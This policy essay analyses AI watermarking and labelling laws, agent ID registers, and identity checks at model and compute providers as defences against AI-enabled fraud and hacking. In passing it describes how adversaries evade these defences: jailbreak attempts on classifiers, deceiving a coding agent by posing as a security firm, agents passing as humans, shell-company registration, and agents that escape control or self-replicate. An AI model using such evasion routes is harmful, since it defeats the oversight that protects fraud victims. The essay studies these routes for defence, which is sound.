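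In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. About 190 organizations have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Uuk reports that the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, because marking shorter texts could harm their quality. A threshold is sensible given the statistics, but if companies don't have to mark shorter texts, the code leaves out most scam text messages and probably many phishing emails.

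The law does solve one problem for honest companies, because if every large company has to add a watermark, none of them loses customers to a big rival by doing so. According to Aaronson, OpenAI decided against using the 2022 watermark mostly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor without one. That fear had some basis, since Nemecek and colleagues note press reports of users cancelling their subscriptions after Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. A tool that claimed to remove the mark collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

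Evidence on compliance comes mostly from the companies. By December 2026, Anthropic had listed text watermarks for all 19 models in its compliance table, but warned that six older ones may not carry the mark reliably under some settings. Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders can't confirm such statements because they can't inspect the systems or compare a model's marked and unmarked answers. They want companies to release matched pairs of these answers and submit to accredited audits.

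Few people can check text for a watermark. OpenAI gives its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms. Anthropic's is open to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and schools, and to some businesses that have to check their own output. A pensioner who gets a suspicious email can't use either detector. Opening them to everyone would help her, but it would also let fraudsters check their emails for watermarks before sending them.

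China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms more duties. AI services must add visible labels to content that might confuse the public, and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that is, or appears to be, AI-generated. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. Platforms are easier to punish than anonymous uploaders, so the rules should catch more unlabelled content than a duty on AI companies alone. It is hard to measure how much still gets through, because counting unlabelled AI content requires recognizing it first. California's law is narrower. CEPA, a think tank, notes that it requires large providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text.

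### Do labels make everything else look genuine?

If people get used to seeing labels on AI content, they may start to trust whatever has no label. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020 in experiments with fact-check warnings on news headlines. The warnings made people less likely to believe the false headlines that carried them. But people who saw warnings on some headlines also rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. This "implied truth effect", as the researchers called it, disappeared when they also marked true headlines as verified.

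AI labels may not have quite the same effect, because "made by AI" doesn't mean "false". In experiments Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2024, people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. The drop was about a third as large as for headlines labelled "false". Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whose comments Uuk summarizes, points to evidence that people engage significantly less with media once they know AI made it. So a charity that labels an AI illustration may lose some of its audience, a loss that a fraud ring avoids by leaving off the label.

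Whether people would be right to trust unlabelled content depends on whether they want to avoid all AI content or only deceptive fakes. Suppose a website has 1,000 images, of which 600 are real photos, 300 are harmless AI images and 100 are AI fakes meant to deceive. If all the harmless AI images have labels and none of the fakes do, 700 images remain unlabelled. An unlabelled image is then more likely to be a real photo (86% instead of 60%), but also more likely to be a deceptive fake (14% instead of 10%). More than a third of the fakes would need labels before the chance that an unlabelled image is a fake fell below the original 10%.

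A phone carrier might refuse calls without a valid signature, but a website couldn't screen out unmarked AI output the same way, because real photos and human writing don't have AI marks either.

### What watermarks can do

Many people who misuse AI take no precautions. A student may paste an essay straight from a chatbot, and a casual adversary may not know that the text carries a mark. A platform could also combine messages that are too short to test one by one. If a romance scammer on a dating app uses a watermarked model and 65% of the tokens are green, a single 40-token message scores 1.9 on the simple test, but ten such messages together score 6. The app would still need access to the detector, and the scammer could switch models after the first ban.

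For text without a watermark, a platform can use software that looks for the typical style of AI writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four such detectors. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, and it stayed largely accurate on passages of under 50 words and on text altered by tools meant to disguise it. These detectors don't need the AI company's cooperation, so they can identify text from adversaries whom watermarks miss. But they offer no guaranteed limit on false alarms, and models have changed a great deal since those tests.

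Watermarks are also useful for filtering AI text out of training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that AI developers, who collect huge amounts of text from the web, need to exclude synthetic text because it is often worse than human writing. Most people who post AI text online have no reason to hide it from a developer's filter, and missing a few pages does little harm. A developer can detect its own watermark with its own key, but would need other companies' help to detect theirs.

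Signed file data suits publishers who want people to know where their pictures come from. A news agency can sign a photo, and a reader with the right software can check that the agency signed it and that nobody has changed the file since. A forger can't easily sign in the agency's name, though a signed photo could still show a staged scene. A signature also does for real photos what the "verified" marks did for true headlines in Pennycook's experiments. Many genuine photos will still reach readers without a signature, because websites and apps can remove the data when they re-save the picture.

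## What would registers and IDs for agents change?

IDs for AI agents would do little to stop a fraud ring unless businesses turned away agents that lacked one. Even then, the ring could register a shell company, use somebody else's ID or have its agent pass as a person. IDs should hinder the ring most where people also have to show a credential, such as when making a payment or opening a bank account.

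### What each design records

The simplest design gives an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session with Claude. Anyone who deals with the instance can use the ID to look up facts about the system behind it, such as whether it has a safety certificate and whom to call if it malfunctions. An aircraft's registration similarly identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to information about all 747s.

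Hadfield and colleagues propose an ID that leads to the operator without naming it, called a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. "Pairwise" normally means that each business sees a different identifier, so a hotel and an airline can't compare notes on the same customer. The travel firm's booking agent would use it like this:

1. The firm registers the agent with an independent registry, which records the firm as the responsible party. The firm can add a profile that lists the agent's AI model, its provider and what it may do.
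2. The registry issues an identifier. Like a licence plate, it means little to anyone without access to the register.
3. When the agent contacts a hotel, the hotel can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists or ask for parts of the profile. A bank might demand more before a large transfer, such as proof that the firm authorized it.
4. If the agent does harm, say by booking fifty rooms nobody wants, the hotel sends a request to the registry. A neutral third party may hold the sensitive data and release it only after a legal process.
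5. The hotel learns the firm's name and can sue.

*How to Count AIs* proposes giving IDs to companies instead of agents. These companies, called "A-corps", would be run by AIs and owned by identifiable people. An A-corp could hold money, sign contracts and be sued, but an action would legally count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The AI in charge could give other agents narrower certificates, for example to spend up to $10,000 before a certain date. A public register would hold the keys for checking certificates, so a bank could confirm in a fraction of a second that an agent belongs to the A-corp and may make a particular payment. A payment above the limit would fail, much as it does on a credit card.

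The A-corp also avoids a problem with giving each agent an ID, which is that agents can copy themselves, split and merge. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system to track these changes, whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. With an A-corp, nobody has to decide whether two copies are the same agent. The company whose certificate was used to approve the payment is responsible, even if the copy that made it no longer exists.

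A Chinese national system hides the owner from businesses by splitting the record between two government agencies. Suppose a shopkeeper wants an agent to order stock:

1. The Ministry of Public Security checks her identity, including her face. It gives the State Information Center a reference number but not her name.
2. The Center links the number to the agent's cryptographic key and issues a credential showing that a verified person stands behind the agent.
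3. A supplier can check this credential each time the agent contacts it. The supplier sees neither the name nor the number.
4. If the agent defrauds the supplier, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the number and then order the ministry to match it to a name.

| Design | What has the ID | Who can find out who is behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance IDs | Each running instance | Depends on what the ID's issuer discloses | Proposed in 2024 |
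| Pairwise identifiers | An agent | The registry, and others on request or after a legal process | Proposed in August 2026 |
| A-corps | A company run by AIs | The register, and investigators who need to know | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Chinese split record | An agent | A legal authority that orders both agencies to help | Built, with public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |

Laws for something like the A-corp may come soon. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill on this form of legal personhood for agents, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026.

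China has gone furthest in issuing IDs. According to Geopolitechs, a site about Chinese technology policy, a government document from May 2026 discusses registration platforms and digital identities for agents. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that China published its first national standards for connecting agents in June. The standards are guidance, and the first round of ID codes covered just over 2,000 agents, according to the state broadcaster's report *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (央视新闻, 2026).

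Two more platforms followed. Alibaba Cloud and China's internet registry launched one in the autumn to issue agents with "digital passports", according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). The other, for registering agents and looking up their IDs, was launched on 4 November at a conference in Wuzhen, according to the science newspaper 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026). Neither report mentions a record that is split between two agencies, so they don't show that the system described above has opened to the public.

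### Getting past the register

If nobody asks for the ID, a ring that doesn't register loses little under any of these designs. Under the pairwise design, each business decides whether to check, and current Chinese law doesn't require anyone to get the split-record credential. Unregistered operators would miss some benefits, such as an A-corp's ability to sue a supplier that doesn't deliver, but a ring that plans to disappear with the money has little reason to sue.

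Many honest agents would be missing from the register too, because a company can't register agents it doesn't know it has. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, people in most organizations now use agents without the organization's approval, and directors often don't know about it.

A criminal ring that wants an ID can register a shell company. Tracing the agent then leads only to the shell, and the victim has nobody worth suing. Hadfield and colleagues don't specify how a registry would check who is behind an agent, although their design depends on it. An A-corp's owners normally risk only what they put into the company. *How to Count AIs* says courts can make owners pay personally if the company has too little money or serves as cover for fraud. That works only if the court can find the real owner rather than a paid stand-in. A compulsory deposit, like the letter of credit suggested for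 phone carriers, would probably work better.

The Chinese system should stop most registrations under invented identities, since the ministry checks faces against its own records. It is weaker against real people who rent out their identities. The ministry checks each person only once, so a ring that pays somebody $100 could link 1,000 agents to them at 10 cents each. The registry can cancel all of that person's agents at once, and the ring would then have to pay somebody else. If this happened after every ten frauds, the ring would pay $10 per fraud instead of 10 cents.

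But only authorized government agencies can request such a cancellation. A shop can block one bad agent but can't see which others have the same owner, so the ring can send the next one. Pairwise identifiers have a similar weakness, because two shops that see different identifiers for the same operator can't warn each other about it. The more a design hides operators from businesses, the more it depends on the registry to act quickly on complaints.

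A stolen ID works until somebody cancels it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that attackers can steal an agent's credentials, and can also insert new instructions into the agent without changing the underlying model. Narrow permissions limit the damage. A thief who steals a certificate for hotel bookings up to $500 can't use it to empty the travel firm's bank account, although any fraudulent bookings would still be traced to the firm.

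### Why both sides need a duty

Some businesses would check IDs without being forced to, because they want to be able to sue somebody if a deal goes wrong. *How to Count AIs* gives several reasons why voluntary checks wouldn't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator. Deceptive agents will present false IDs, and they risk little if the law doesn't punish it. A seller of illegal goods prefers anonymous customers. Many honest businesses would also prefer not to check IDs too carefully, because checks cost money and may drive customers away.

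The paper therefore proposes that agents taking economically significant actions must present a valid credential and that businesses must check it. If only operators had a duty, the ring would ignore it and shops would go on accepting its orders. With a duty only on shops, most honest agents would have no standard credential to show, so shops would have to refuse them or accept whatever they offered.

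One of the proposed penalties would make a business that fails to check jointly liable for the harm. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 orders a month from unregistered agents and earns $5 on each. Twenty of the orders are fraudulent and cost other people $400 each, or $8,000 in total. The shop has no reason to refuse the orders, because it makes $5,000 and somebody else bears the loss. If it had to pay for the harm, it would lose $3,000 and start refusing unregistered agents. It would accept them again if victims recovered less than $5,000 of the $8,000, so the penalty would work only if the courts were fairly effective.

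In this example the shop also turns away 980 honest orders to stop 20 fraudulent ones. Some of the honest customers would register their agents and come back, but others would go elsewhere or give up.

Hadfield and colleagues prefer to keep checks optional for most transactions. Their design could start with voluntary adoption by industry and no new law, and it spares a hotel from checking IDs for a $60 booking. But it would leave the least careful businesses to decide for themselves, and those are the ones a ring would look for. (Hadfield's own proposal for a register does include a general duty to check.)

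### How agents identify themselves today

Web Bot Auth is a method for signing an agent's requests to websites. The company behind the agent publishes a public key at its web address, and websites use it to confirm that a request came from that company's agent. This makes it hard for a criminal ring to impersonate ChatGPT's agent. But the ring can buy a domain and sign requests in its own name, as spammers do with email, so websites also need to know which signers to trust.

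Payment networks can approve agents on behalf of shops. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop recognize agents that Visa has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents a digital token to pay with, so they don't need the customer's card number. A network that cancels an agent's approval can cut that agent off from many shops at once.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses a different problem, using signed "mandates" to show that a customer authorized a purchase. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed the protocol in *Beyond the Mandate* and found 11 places where an attacker might interfere. They concluded that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase is what the user wanted, because somebody may have manipulated the information the agent relied on. For example, a message from the ring's agent might persuade an honest shopping agent to buy from a fake shop.

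These tools are still changing. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) notes that Google released version 0.2.0 of AP2 on 28 April 2026. On the same day, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, announced that it would develop standards for trusted agent interactions.

Many honest operators couldn't show a credential even if a business asked for one. Only one of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index was known to sign its requests. In figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organizations treated agents as having their own identity, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. A shared key gives an agent access but doesn't show which agent is using it.

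In the earlier example of 900 honest and 100 malicious agents, suppose 21.9% of the honest agents and none of the malicious ones had a credential. A business that refused every agent without one would turn away about seven honest agents for every malicious one. Refusing agents without credentials by default across the internet would therefore be a bad idea today.

Common standards would help, but Otsuka and colleagues found none that covers an agent's identity from registration to retirement. Existing tools work reasonably well when a customer authorizes one agent. If that agent passes the job to a second agent, which passes it to a third, a hotel has no standard way to check that the third still acts for the customer.

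### Agents that pass as people

*How to Count AIs* promises that its rules wouldn't impose new identity checks on people who act for themselves. The promise is attractive, but it gives the ring an easy way to evade the rules. If agents need an ID to buy something and people don't, the ring can program its agent to behave like a person.

A shop then has to detect the disguise, which was hard for Amazon when Perplexity's assistant looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. The alternative is to make everyone prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems can create this kind of friction, and recommend collecting as little data as possible. That protects privacy but doesn't help somebody whose browser fails the test, perhaps because they use privacy software or a screen reader.

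So the promise to leave people alone conflicts with the aim of stopping disguised agents. A legislature could accept that some disguised agents will get through, or ask people for more proof. The choice is easier for actions that already require proof from everyone.

### Checks where the stakes are high

A bank has to identify anyone who opens an account, so an agent gains nothing there by passing as a person. Card payments also need a credential from every buyer, and companies that rent out computing power generally require an account and a payment method. These credentials usually belong to a person or company. An agent ID would add a record of which agent acted and what its operator had allowed it to do.

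Hadfield and colleagues favour stricter requirements for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesize biological material. I think these requirements could hurt adversaries more than a general register would, although nobody has tested this. A ring can read websites and send messages without an ID, but it usually needs a way to receive money eventually. Far fewer companies run payment networks than run websites, and regulators can inspect payment companies and revoke their licences. A bank can also freeze a ring's money, whereas a ring can try again if a website blocks its agent.

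Honest users would also face fewer checks if IDs were required only for payments. If the travel firm's agent compares prices on 200 websites and makes one booking, a general rule would require 201 checks, but a payments rule would require one. A hobbyist whose agent only summarizes the news wouldn't need an ID under the payments rule.

Adversaries who don't need these services would escape. A state that spreads propaganda through free accounts may never make a payment that anyone would check. A ring can also ask its victims for cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies could train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. This might restrain an agent that has escaped its operator's control, but a ring would give that instruction. *How to Count AIs* also warns that some AI companies won't cooperate and that users can remove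 such safeguards, and links to a public version of an OpenAI model with most of its safeguards removed.

Refusing to supply computing power could be effective against agents that have no operator. *How to Count AIs* compares an AI model's stolen parameters to DNA in a test tube, because they can't do anything until somebody runs them. An agent that had copied itself would need to pay for computing power, and sellers might prefer customers they could sue. But this leverage may not last. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research published by Anthropic in October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to replicate without access to a data centre.

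### A fraudulent shopping agent

Suppose the ring buys 1,000 stolen card numbers for $10 each. Its agent uses each to order a $200 phone. Banks and shops stop four in five orders, and the ring resells the other 200 phones for $150 each. It takes in $30,000, spends $10,000 and keeps $20,000.

Suppose a law now requires all shopping agents to register, but shops and card networks don't check whether they have. The ring ignores the law and earns as much as before. If shops ask for an ID but accept any registered one, the ring spends $500 to register one shell company and still keeps $19,500. Investigators can then trace the 200 frauds only to that shell company. Meanwhile, a small firm with an honest shopping agent has to register and gets no protection from fraud in return.

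This would change if card networks declined any agent's payment without a valid credential, and limited each new credential to $1,000 of purchases until it had a clean record for a few months. Each shell company could then buy only five phones, so the ring would need 40 companies. Without the limit, the ring could use one credential to place all its orders in an hour, while cardholders may take weeks to notice the fraud.

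The ring could avoid paying for the shell companies by having its agent fill in the payment form as a person would. Suppose shops recognize half of these orders as automated. Before the rule, shops accepted them anyway because honest agents' orders looked the same. Now they can refuse automated orders without a credential.

To stop the rest, banks could ask cardholders to approve every purchase on their phones, whether a person or an agent makes it. The last row of the table assumes that ten of the 200 orders would still get through, because some cardholders approve requests without reading them.

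| Measure and the ring's response | Phones obtained | Spent on shell companies | Ring's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register that nobody checks, ring ignores it | 200 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Register that shops check only for an ID, ring buys one shell company | 200 | $500 | $19,500 |
| Refusal at payment, ring buys 40 shell companies | 200 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Refusal at payment, agent passes as a person | 100 | $0 | $5,000 |
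| Approval on the cardholder's phone for everyone | 10 | $0 | −$8,500 |

If refused at payment, the ring would pass as a person, so the rule would cut its profit by three-quarters but not put it out of business. A check that applies to everybody, rather than an agent ID, would put it out of business.

Both measures would inconvenience honest customers. If the same shops received 10,000 honest orders from agents and 5% of them came from agents without a credential, refusing those orders at payment would block 500 of them. Phone approval would add a step to every purchase, and some people wouldn't have their phone with them, as happened in Google's login experiments.

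The ring could also stop using stolen cards and open a fake shop that persuades honest agents to buy phones that don't exist. Those agents would have valid credentials, so their payments wouldn't be refused. But the ring would then need a bank account to receive card payments, and could lose it as the sellers of counterfeit software did.

### Who might lose from agent IDs

Small developers have the most reason to worry, because businesses may treat agents without credentials as rogue once most honest agents have them. Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" among the risks of the OpenID Foundation's proposals for agents, presumably meaning that websites would admit only recognized agents.

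Hadfield and colleagues would reply that their checks are optional and depend on the risk. *How to Count AIs* offers a version limited to high-risk fields and predicts that existing company registers could handle A-corps fairly smoothly. These replies hold as long as businesses use their freedom not to check. But a big shopping site could still demand an ID for every visit, and neither proposal has a rule against it. A cheap public credential available to any adult would help small developers more, although it would also be cheaper for the ring.

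Whoever issues or checks the IDs gains power over everyone who needs one. A card network might approve its partners' agents faster than their competitors'. Alibaba Cloud, which has its own agent business, helped design the "digital passport" platform and was the first to connect to it. IT168 quotes both Alibaba Cloud and the internet registry promising to keep the platform open. 科技日报 reports that an initiative announced at the Wuzhen conference also calls for open, non-discriminatory and transparent standards. These promises would mean more if a rejected developer could appeal to somebody independent. Hadfield and colleagues assign the register to third parties, which avoids some conflicts of interest but doesn't by itself provide an appeal.

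IDs could also reveal a lot about people's lives. If an agent shows the same ID when it books a clinic, buys medicine and looks for a lawyer, the three records can be linked. Pairwise identifiers, which are different for each business the agent deals with, make the records harder to link. *How to Count AIs* also proposes withholding the owner's name from the business in ordinary transactions, much as a shop can accept a card without knowing much about the cardholder.

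The Chinese system protects people from businesses better than from the state. Its designers argue a leak at one of the two agencies would not connect names to agents, and an official who wanted to identify someone would leave a record at both. They concede that one government controls both agencies and can compel them to cooperate. The State Information Center can see which agents belong to the same unnamed person, and neither agency tells that person when an investigator identifies them. No oversight body can currently combine the two agencies' records to look for abuse. The designers say such a system is defensible only where courts credibly restrain the authorities, and they don't claim this is true of China.

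Keeping owners' identities secret also hurts victims. A supplier cheated by an agent in this system can't find out who owns it without persuading the authorities to start a trace. If the loss is $50, the authorities may well decide a trace isn't worth the trouble.

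## Can identity checks at model and computing providers stop malicious agents?

Identity checks can keep most adversaries away from the strongest closed models for some months, until open-weight models catch up. They do little to stop agents that run on models anyone can already download, and those models are good enough for fraud and many computer break-ins.

An agent needs a model and a computer to run it on, so two kinds of provider can check who is behind it. A company that serves a model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, receives every request and can refuse it or close the account. A company that rents out computing power knows who pays and how many machines they use, but it usually can't see what the software is doing. If the fraud ring builds its agent on Claude, Anthropic has a chance to stop it. If the ring runs an open-weight model instead, only the company renting it a server has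 that chance, and neither kind of provider does if the ring runs the model on its own computer.

### Checks on people who rent computers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud companies. Its export-control bureau, BIS, said that US providers and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes like those in other industries. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, providers would record every customer's identity, verify the identities of foreign customers, and report certain transactions involving large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also restrict malicious customers' access.

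The proposal does not appear to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, lists it as neither enacted nor finalized. The proposal implemented presidential orders from January 2021 and October 2023, and it lost part of its legal basis when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

If providers had to verify only foreign customers, the ring would likely pose as an American customer, for instance through a US shell company. To prevent this, a provider would have to verify every customer.

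Egan and Heim (2023) argued for such checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a few months before the proposal. They wanted the government to set a threshold of computing power and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The threshold would cover only companies that develop the most powerful models.

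This could help expose someone who secretly trains a dangerous model. But the operator of a malicious agent normally uses a finished model, which takes far less computing. The October 2023 order used a threshold of 10^26 operations for training. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. An agent that processes 100 million tokens on a model with 40 billion active parameters therefore needs about 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the threshold.

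The spending wouldn't stand out either. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had models attack a simulated company network using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At list prices, a full attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A spending threshold low enough to flag a customer who spends $1.19 would also flag hobbyists.

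The Commerce proposal has no such threshold for its identity checks, so it would reach smaller customers. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal's "expansive" definition even covers companies that speed up website delivery or look up domain names. But it might miss companies that install an open-weight model and sell its answers, because the 2021 order defined the covered services as ones where customers can run software of their own choosing. The ring could then buy answers from such a company and would no longer have to rent a server.

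The cost of identity checks would burden small providers most. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) describes most of the group's members as small or medium-sized businesses. If an identity-checking system cost $200,000 a year, a cloud company with $1 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of that revenue on it, while one with $5 million would spend 4%.

### Vetted access to the strongest models

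AI companies introduced their own checks without waiting for a law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. According to a report cited by Fortune (2026), Anthropic had privately warned senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organizations that defend or maintain important software.

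In June, Anthropic released the next version in two forms. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small vetted group. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable. At launch, if the classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable's abilities, a weaker model took over.

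Vetting would be pointless if anyone could get the public version to do the same work. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none. But AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every such jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and expensive.

The same split continues in the current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of reduced safeguards that security teams can now apply for.

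| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Photo ID for individuals, registration details for organizations, a description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | Proof of earlier security work, background checks, tighter account security | Two weeks, now longer because of demand |
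| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Authority to test such systems, review in collaboration with the US government | None |

OpenAI also relies on identity checks, but it opened access to more people earlier. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams would get access. The company argued that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and favoured objective criteria, such as strong KYC.

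OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers that followed in August, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI tested how often its models would help with advanced hacking requests, such as getting past a login. The ordinary model helped with 1.5% of them. Blue access raised this only to 2.0%. The specialist model available through Red helped with 95.0%.

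Those figures suggest how valuable an approved Red account would be to an adversary, who could steal one or pay an employee of an approved firm to misuse the firm's access. OpenAI has therefore required hardware security keys for individual accounts since September, and Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organization. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

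Some of the evidence meets Spence's condition better than the rest. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier with a company registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference. A criminal ring could buy an old company, put up a website and have an AI write the test report. Finding two certified testers who will agree to be named is harder. A firm can also qualify with a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. Finding flaws used to require skill, but AI now does it so readily that the credit may become a weaker signal.

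### How adversaries get models today

Many adversaries get access by opening an account. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware. Any checks at sign-up had failed to keep these users out. The total excludes malicious users whom Anthropic didn't detect or the checks deterred, so it doesn't measure how well the checks work overall.

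States use ordinary commercial models too. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company and were doing defensive testing. Such a group could probably also produce a company's paperwork for an identity check.

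Some adversaries need accounts in bulk. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on its answers. That is about 670 exchanges per account, so if each account cost $1 to set up, the sign-up checks added about 0.15 cents to the cost of each exchange.

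Others buy access from somebody who already has it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combine automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. An illicit reseller passes on requests from people the provider has never checked, and checking the reseller's identity does not identify those people.

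Attackers don't need new models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that use AI agents, told a conference that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome. In one case an attacker named a healthcare organization in Argentina and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and the agents' tools gave the typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Keeping the best models from these attackers therefore couldn't have prevented most of the attacks. The victims needed to install fixes that already existed.

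### How long the lead lasts

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI compared them on short technical tasks and on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests. The research group Epoch AI published a later estimate, listed in its *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
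|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | 4 on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated attacks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

By Epoch AI's estimate, a capability that companies withhold in December 2026 would be free to download around June or July 2027. The gap could be longer for the most recent advances. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

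Once a model's parameters are public, its developer can't ban users, monitor them or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because people who have the parameters can often undo that training. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but a few repeated attempts got past these refusals.

Checks on rented computers might extend the delay somewhat. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year or less. So there may be a period when an open model is available but needs a bigger computer than most adversaries own. A KYC rule for cloud companies could then make the model harder to use anonymously, provided that the rule also covered foreign providers and companies selling ready-installed models.

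### When a delay is worth having

A delay helps if defenders can find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them before adversaries have an equally capable open model. Suppose a software company uses Mythos to find a flaw in the first month and releases a fix in the third. If 90% of its customers have installed the fix by the sixth month, an open model that finds the flaw in the seventh threatens only the other 10%. If most customers update only once a year, the delay protects few of them.

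Project Glasswing was an attempt to use the time this way. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project in June 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* gives priority in further rounds to essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. Volunteers maintain much of that software and can't easily pay for large scans. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, and these may matter as much as access.

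Defenders seem to have used the time well. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update by November, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Nobody can say how many of these fixes depended on restricted models, because defenders also used AI tools that anyone could buy.

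Publishing a security fix can also reveal the flaw it fixes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. An attacker who can read the fix doesn't need a model good enough to discover the flaw, so restricting the best models gives no protection at this stage, but shipping fixes faster would. At that price, an attack is probably too expensive for someone with a grudge, but cheap for a criminal who can use it on thousands of victims.

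A six-month delay does little against fraud. The models that played a dishonest seller in Squire's experiment were already persuasive enough for fraud, and software updates can't stop a pensioner from trusting a scammer with a friendly voice. The delay also doesn't help an organization that has ignored known weaknesses for years.

### Who is kept out

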